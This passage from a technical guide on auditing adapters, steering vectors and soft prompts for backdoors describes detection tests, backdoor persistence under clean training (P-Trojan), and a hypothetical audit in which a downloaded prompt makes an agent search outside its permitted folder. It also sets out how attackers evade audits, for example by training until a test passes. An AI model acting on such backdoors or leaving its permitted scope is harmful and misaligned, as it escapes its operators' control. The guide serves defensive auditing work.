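5. Discard prompts whose pictures vary more with the adapter than without it. Among the rest, choose the one whose pictures agree best with those from the other prompts while differing from the base model's pictures.

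The second step saves the most work, because generating pictures is slow and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. The chosen prompt for an adapter of the video-game character Chun-Li contained "chunli" inside longer invented words, and the one for a watercolour style contained "watercolour" and related descriptions. SCOPE does not have to find the exact trigger word, as long as the resulting pictures show the concept.

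Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between these pictures and reference pictures of the true concept, where 0 is a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.114. The best competing method without prior information scored 0.383, and PEZ, which had access to pictures of the concept, scored 0.183.

In a test of each adapter against its true concept and one wrong concept, SCOPE accepted 98% of the true concepts and about 2% of the wrong ones. PAIA accepted all the true concepts but also about 10% of the wrong ones. PAIA is therefore less likely to miss a concept on the hub's list, but SCOPE can find concepts that aren't on it.

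SCOPE assumes that the main concept leaves the strongest trace in the adapter's input directions. A creator who knows the method could attack it by weakening that trace or strengthening others. SCOPE may also miss an adapter's second purpose. If an adapter mainly applies a watercolour style but also produces pictures of a real person, SCOPE is designed to return the watercolour style. The auditor would still need to check for the person by name or examine the lower-ranked prompts.

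### How examples shape a steering vector

A computed steering vector can be easier to audit than an adapter, because the maker may be able to supply everything used to compute it. Its direction is the average difference between the model's activations on texts with some attribute and on paired texts without it.

The average includes every consistent difference between the two sides, whether or not the maker intended it. Suppose the pairs are meant to contrast concise answers with wordy ones. If the concise answers also tend to comply with dubious requests while the wordy ones refuse them, the vector will point partly towards compliance. Careless selection or deliberate tampering can cause this. The formatting vector from Aidakhmetov and colleagues had both an advertised effect and a harmful one.

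A small example shows why the harmful part can be hard to notice. Let **a** be the direction for concise answers and **r** a direction that makes refusals less likely, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the supplied vector is

**v** = **a** + 0.3**r**.

The cosine similarity between **v** and **a** is 1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96, so the vector looks almost exactly as advertised. But applying it at strength 8 also moves the model's activations 2.4 units along **r**. Whether that is enough to change the model's answers depends on the model and can't be determined from the similarity score.

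### Checking a steering vector

Besides the usual records, the auditor should ask for the full set of pairs, the layer, the token position and any chat template. The auditor then checks the examples first and the behaviour second.

1. **Read the pairs.** Twenty pairs are few enough for a person to read in full. The two texts in each pair should differ in the advertised attribute and as little else as possible. Look for differences in topic, length, language, politeness and willingness to help.
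2. **Recompute the vector.** As with a KV cache, the result should match the file to within rounding error. A mismatch means that the maker used other pairs or settings, or changed the numbers afterwards. A match shows only that the vector came from these pairs, so it does not replace reading them.
3. **Leave out one pair at a time.** A single pair can dominate the average if its difference is unusually large, and the vector will then change sharply without it. If all 20 pairs contain the same small bias, leaving one out will change almost nothing.
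4. **Compare directions.** Write new pairs for the same attribute, compute a vector from them, and compare it with the supplied one. Also compare the supplied vector with directions for behaviours that it should not affect, such as refusal, flattery or hostility towards a group.
5. **Test side effects.** Run the paired test, and add the auditor's own vector as a further condition.

The fourth check needs a baseline. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. In the example above, **v** has a similarity of 0.29 to **r**, about 18 times as large. But activations in a real model are not random, and even an untampered vector for concise answers may overlap somewhat with refusal. The auditor should compare **v**'s overlap with **r** to that of several vectors made from trusted pairs.

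The auditor can also test the part of **v** that the advertised attribute does not explain, by subtracting the portion that lies along the trusted vector and running the model with only the remainder. In the example, the remainder is 0.3**r**, so any loss of refusals would be separate from the effect of concise answers. The remainder will never be exactly zero, because two honestly made sets of pairs give slightly different vectors. As in the snapping test, a random change of the same size provides a control.

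A steering vector's effects, like an adapter's, can depend on its strength, so side-effect tests should cover the full range of strengths that users can choose. Sample stories, like those supplied with the Kimi control vectors, can show that a vector changes writing style, but they provide little evidence of how it affects refusals.

A steering vector is less suited to a backdoor than an adapter. An adapter's change, *BAx*, depends on the input *x*, so it can be large for a trigger and close to zero for everything else. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the input, so side effects such as weaker refusals should often appear without a trigger. Tests still need a variety of inputs because later layers can make the vector's effect differ between them.

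Some makers train a steering vector instead of computing it from pairs. The auditor then can't recompute it exactly and has to rely on comparing directions and testing behaviour. For a common attribute such as conciseness, writing 20 new pairs and computing a replacement may take less time than either check.

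## Deciding whether to use, rebuild or reject the artifact

Some findings are reason enough to reject an artifact whatever the other tests found, such as a file that tries to run code or vectors of the wrong length for the base model. Most results, however, only raise or lower the auditor's estimate of how likely a hidden fault is.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose 1 adapter in 100 has a backdoor, and an auditor tests adapters with the output comparison from Bulut, which flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. At those rates, 4,800 adapters would divide as follows.

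| Result | Backdoored | Clean | Chance of a backdoor given this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 41 | 99 | 41 / 140 ≈ 29% |
| Pass | 7 | 4,653 | 7 / 4,660 ≈ 0.15% |

Most flagged adapters are clean because clean adapters far outnumber backdoored ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.15%.

Working in odds makes it easier to add more evidence. The odds of a backdoor start at 1 to 99. A flag is 41 times as likely for a backdoored adapter as for a clean one, so it multiplies the odds by 41, giving 41 to 99, which is again a probability of 29%. A pass multiplies the odds by (7/48) / (47/48), or about 0.15.

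The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Nobody knows how many shared artifacts have backdoors, and if the share is 1 in 1,000, a flagged artifact has only about a 4% chance of having one. The false positive rate could also be nearly 10%. With the original 1-in-100 assumption, a flagged artifact would then have about an 8% chance of having a backdoor, though the chance for an artifact that passes would hardly change.

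The calculation also assumes the attacker doesn't know about the test. An attacker who does can run it on the adapter and keep training until the adapter passes. If this reduced the number of backdoored adapters caught from 41 of 48 to 5 of 48, a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.9%.

A second test adds information only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two independent tests with the rates above both flag an adapter, the odds that the flags are correct are 41 × 41 to 99, a probability of about 94%. If the second test always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 29%.

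Bulut's results on fully retrained models show how strongly tests can overlap. The language model that read the summaries of weight changes gave the same verdict on all 31 pages it reviewed twice. It also wrongly flagged 12 of 960 clean models, and a simple script that read the same pages flagged eight of those 12. At its usual false alarm rate, the script would have flagged about one of them. Combining different kinds of evidence helped more. The weight summaries and the output comparison each missed some of the 47 backdoored models, but together they caught all 47.

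A soft prompt containing a backdoor with a rare trigger could pass a verbalization, the snapping test and a paired test on ordinary questions, because none of them includes the trigger. Passing all three is therefore roughly as much evidence against such a backdoor as passing one.

The acceptable probability of a backdoor depends on how much harm it could do. If a backdoor would cost a company $1 million, a 0.15% chance of one is an expected loss of $1,500. The company should use the artifact only if it is worth over $1,500 more than the best alternative.

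### Using something else instead

The simplest alternative is a written prompt, which the recipient can read. The table compares written skills with soft prompts in tests by Tao and colleagues, scored out of 100. The first three rows are for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the others are for one with 35 billion.

| Task | No skill | Written skill | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from search results | 68.1 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
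| Mathematics | 22.4 | 52.0 | 64.5 |
| Questions about scanned documents | 86.9 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Searching office documents (agent) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.8 |
| Spreadsheets (agent) | 39.6 | 52.5 | 28.2 |
| Household tasks (agent) | 57.5 | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Choosing the written skill would have lowered the score on search questions by 4.5 points, but on spreadsheets it would have avoided a soft prompt that did worse than no skill. The main drawback of a written skill is often its length. The one for search questions was 2,035 tokens long, while the soft prompt was 32.

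An automated procedure produced these written skills by revising the text according to test results. A quick replacement may do worse. On the search questions, a skill written by a person scored 66.3 and one written by a language model scored 65.0, both below the score with no skill.

A recipient who needs the extra performance can train a new soft prompt from text and data that someone has read. Tao and colleagues used 400 examples for the search questions. With 40 examples, the soft prompt scored 70 to 71, about the same as the written skill, and with 200 it scored 73 to 74. The recipient also needs separate questions to choose among saved versions, because the version with the lowest training loss often didn't score best on the task.

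Reading a few hundred question-and-answer pairs is manageable. Agent tasks take more work because the training examples are whole solutions, which Tao and colleagues got from a stronger model. Poisoned examples can also look harmless, so recipients are safer writing their own examples than reading the maker's. Retraining does not protect against a backdoor in the base model.

The third option is to use a verbalization as the new prompt. The descriptions from Kongsomjit and colleagues kept only about a third of the soft prompts' performance. But about 84% of the descriptions worked at least as well as a generic instruction to predict the output, and 25% worked at least as well as the correct task description. They also worked on GPT-4o mini, where soft prompts made for Llama could not. A verbalization can be a useful first draft of a written prompt, but training a translator takes about three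 days for each new base model, so a recipient who already knows the task would do better to write the instructions directly.

### Masking or shrinking the vectors

Some methods try to repair an artifact instead of replacing it. *Dynamic Prompt Corruption* masks parts of a soft prompt that interfere with a model's reasoning. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, noticed that a soft prompt can help with some questions and spoil the answers to others. Wrong answers were more common when the later steps of the reasoning still drew heavily on the soft prompt instead of on the question and the earlier steps. The method works on one question at a time:

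1. Let the model answer with the whole soft prompt. Measure how strongly each token influenced each later one by multiplying the attention between them by its gradient, which shows how much a small change in that attention would affect the loss.
2. In the last layer, find the tokens in the second half of the reasoning that the soft prompt influenced more strongly than it influenced the first half on average. If there are too many of them, treat the prompt as harmful for this question.
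3. In the early layers, find the virtual token with the most influence on the question and the reasoning. Mask it, set the smallest 10% of the other vectors' values to zero, and answer again.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 64.9% with no prompt, 65.5% with an ordinary soft prompt and 67.6% with Dynamic Prompt Corruption. Across three models and three sets of problems, the method raised the soft prompt's accuracy by 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points. It requires a complete extra pass of reasoning to decide what to mask.

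Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test any backdoors. Masking the most influential vector might disable a backdoor, but an attacker could spread it across several. Deleting vectors without a good method is also risky. When Fan and colleagues masked a randomly chosen virtual token, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 51.3%, well below the score with no prompt.

Shrinking the learned change has similar limits. Tao and colleagues' household prompt kept most of its benefit when the change was halved. The halved version won 43 games that the starting text had lost and lost none that the text had won. But a backdoor might survive shrinking or added random noise just as well as the useful behaviour does, and nobody seems to have tested either. Snapping leaves only a text prompt, which in this case had none of the benefit of training.

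### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

A common way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data until the backdoor stops working. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this on whole models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted backdoors in a film-review classification task, then retrained the models on clean reviews. They also developed P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive such retraining.

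An attacker using P-Trojan chooses trigger words so that learning the backdoor and learning the real task push the model in similar directions. Training on clean data then tends to strengthen the backdoor as well. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for a simple backdoor.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested clean training on LoRA adapters whose backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates from both studies.

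| Study and backdoor | Model | Before clean training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, simple | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple | Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan | All three | 100% | 100% |
| Huo and colleagues, average of five attacks on adapters | Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 78.4% |

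Clean training can therefore work on a simple backdoor, but the recipient doesn't know which kind the file contains. Cui and colleagues then trained the P-Trojan models on programming and mathematics, and the backdoor still worked 99% to 100% of the time. They had mixed in some clean film reviews to preserve the original skill, and this also helped to preserve the backdoor. Without the reviews, the backdoor's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%.

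Backdoors can also survive much longer clean training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes one planted in a 4-billion-parameter model during its original training. After three successive stages of clean training, its success rates were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%, though a version triggered by a rare string stayed between 10% and 14%. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a retriever, the part of a search agent that finds documents, still had a large gap between its ordinary and triggered results after clean training and pruning.

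A low attack success rate after treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that existing removal methods consistently left models in which further tuning could raise that rate again. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers attackers who try to reactivate what remains of the backdoor using only queries to the model.

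Huo and colleagues' patch leaves the adapter unchanged and corrects the model's activations while it runs. It compares how the base and adapted models represent harmful and harmless requests, then shifts activations in the last eight layers towards the base model's refusal pattern. In the main tests, the patch reduced average attack success rates from 74–78% to 39–50% and lowered mathematics accuracy by at most about two points. Building it took about 15 seconds.

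The patch is a real improvement, but many attacks still succeeded. It also targets weakened refusals, so it may do nothing about a backdoor that makes the model answer a harmless question incorrectly. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to keep the base model's refusal pattern, the patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 55.6% to 21.5%.

None of these persistence tests used a soft prompt. A soft prompt has far fewer numbers than a model, which might make a backdoor either easier or harder to remove. But anyone with enough clean data to attempt a repair can instead use it to train a new prompt from trusted starting vectors. This is usually better because it doesn't depend on removing something the auditor can't see.

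### Limiting the damage if doubt remains

If the recipient still wants to use an artifact, the next step is to limit the harm a hidden fault could do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. This also applies to soft prompts.

- **Tools and data.** Give the agent only the documents and tools that the task needs. The tools should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt may not hold when the backdoor is active. Require a person's approval before the agent sends, deletes or buys anything.
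- **Versions.** Pin the base model to an exact revision and record its hash, along with those of the tokenizer, chat template and artifact. An automatic update could otherwise change the behaviour that the auditor tested.
- **Logs.** Record every tool call and the versions in use. If researchers later discover a trigger, the operator can search the logs for it. Logs may contain private data, so they need access limits too.
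- **New audits.** Repeat the main tests after any change to the configuration, and keep the previous one so that the operator can return to it.

Software can also watch for triggers while the system runs. *LoRAScan* (2026), which works only for adapters, monitors the roughly 5% of places in an adapter where activity is steady on ordinary inputs but rises sharply when a trigger is present. Cui and colleagues tried another activation monitor, BadActs, on a P-Trojan model. It caught 99% of the inputs with triggers but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Blocking every flagged input would make the system frustrating to use, but the operator could require approval for those requests.

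### A worked audit

The following case and its results are hypothetical. A company downloads a soft prompt of 32 virtual tokens that supposedly helps an agent search documents. The agent should search only the folder that the user selects. The auditor builds a copy of the system with made-up documents and starts by examining the soft prompt file.

| Check | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
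| File | A safetensors file with one 16-bit tensor of 32 × 4,096 numbers (262,144 bytes), all finite | It is safe to continue |
| Origin | The hash matches the maker's page, but there is no signature. The maker supplies a written skill of 1,900 tokens and no training data | The company can use the skill, but can't inspect the training examples |
| Nearest words | The 32 vectors match the first 32 tokens of the skill | This fits the maker's account of how training started |
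| Snapping | The original answers 375 of 500 questions correctly and the snapped copy 345 | The vectors have an effect that the words don't explain |
| Verbalization | "Search the documents and answer with a short phrase" | There is nothing new to investigate |
| Refusals | The model refuses 191 of 200 harmful requests without the prompt and 190 with it | There is no sign of a large change |
| Trigger search | No single vocabulary token changes the answer to a sample question only when the soft prompt is present | More complicated triggers are still possible |

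The auditor then runs the paired test with 500 questions and 600 logged search tasks. An extra condition uses random vectors, because *From Noise to Diversity* reports that they produced about the same accuracy as trained soft prompts on mathematics tests in several settings. Without this control, the auditor might attribute a gain to training when any inserted vectors would have produced it.

| Invented condition | Correct answers out of 500 | Tasks out of 600 in which the agent left the folder |
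|---|---|---|
| No skill | 340 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 343 | 0 |
| Written skill | 355 | 0 |
| Downloaded soft prompt | 375 | 9 |

The downloaded prompt gives the most correct answers, but it makes the agent leave the selected folder in nine tasks. The written skill never does this on the same tasks. If the two were equally likely to cause the problem, the chance of a split as uneven as nine to zero would be about 0.4%.

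In all nine tasks, the selected folder doesn't contain the answer. This may be an accidental shortcut that the agent learned because the maker rewarded correct answers without checking where the agent found them. A malicious maker could have produced the same behaviour, and the auditor can't tell which happened without the training data. The auditor also can't calculate the chance of a backdoor, because nobody has measured how often these tests catch backdoored soft prompts or wrongly flag clean ones.

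The company rejects the file because the prompt breaks an important rule and a replacement is available, so it doesn't need to prove malice. Employees write 400 training examples, including some in which the correct response is that the folder doesn't contain the answer. They train a new 32-token prompt, starting from the written skill, and use 200 other questions to choose the best version.

In the invented results, the model with the new prompt answers 370 of the 500 test questions correctly and never leaves the folder in the 600 tasks. It gets 40 questions right that it misses with the written skill, and misses 25 that it gets right with the skill, a difference that could be chance (p ≈ 0.08). The stronger reason to use the new prompt is that it is shorter, which saves 1,868 tokens at each step, or nearly 19,000 in a ten-step task.

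The company approves the new prompt with limits. The search tool blocks access to other folders, and the agent has no tool for sending messages. The audit statement doesn't call the prompt "safe" or "free of backdoors", since the tests couldn't establish either. It reads:

> We rejected the downloaded soft prompt because the agent left the selected folder in 9 of 600 test tasks. We do not know whether the maker intended this. We trained a replacement on 400 examples that our staff wrote and read. With the base model, template and tools listed in the attached record, it answered 370 of 500 test questions correctly, compared with 355 for the written skill, a difference that may be due to chance. The agent never left the selected folder in 600 test tasks, so we are 95% confident that it would do so in less than about 0.5% of similar tasks. We have not ruled out hidden behaviour on inputs unlike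 those we tested. We checked the base model's hash against its developer's but did not audit the model for backdoors. We approve the replacement only for read-only document search in this configuration, and any change to the configuration requires a new audit.
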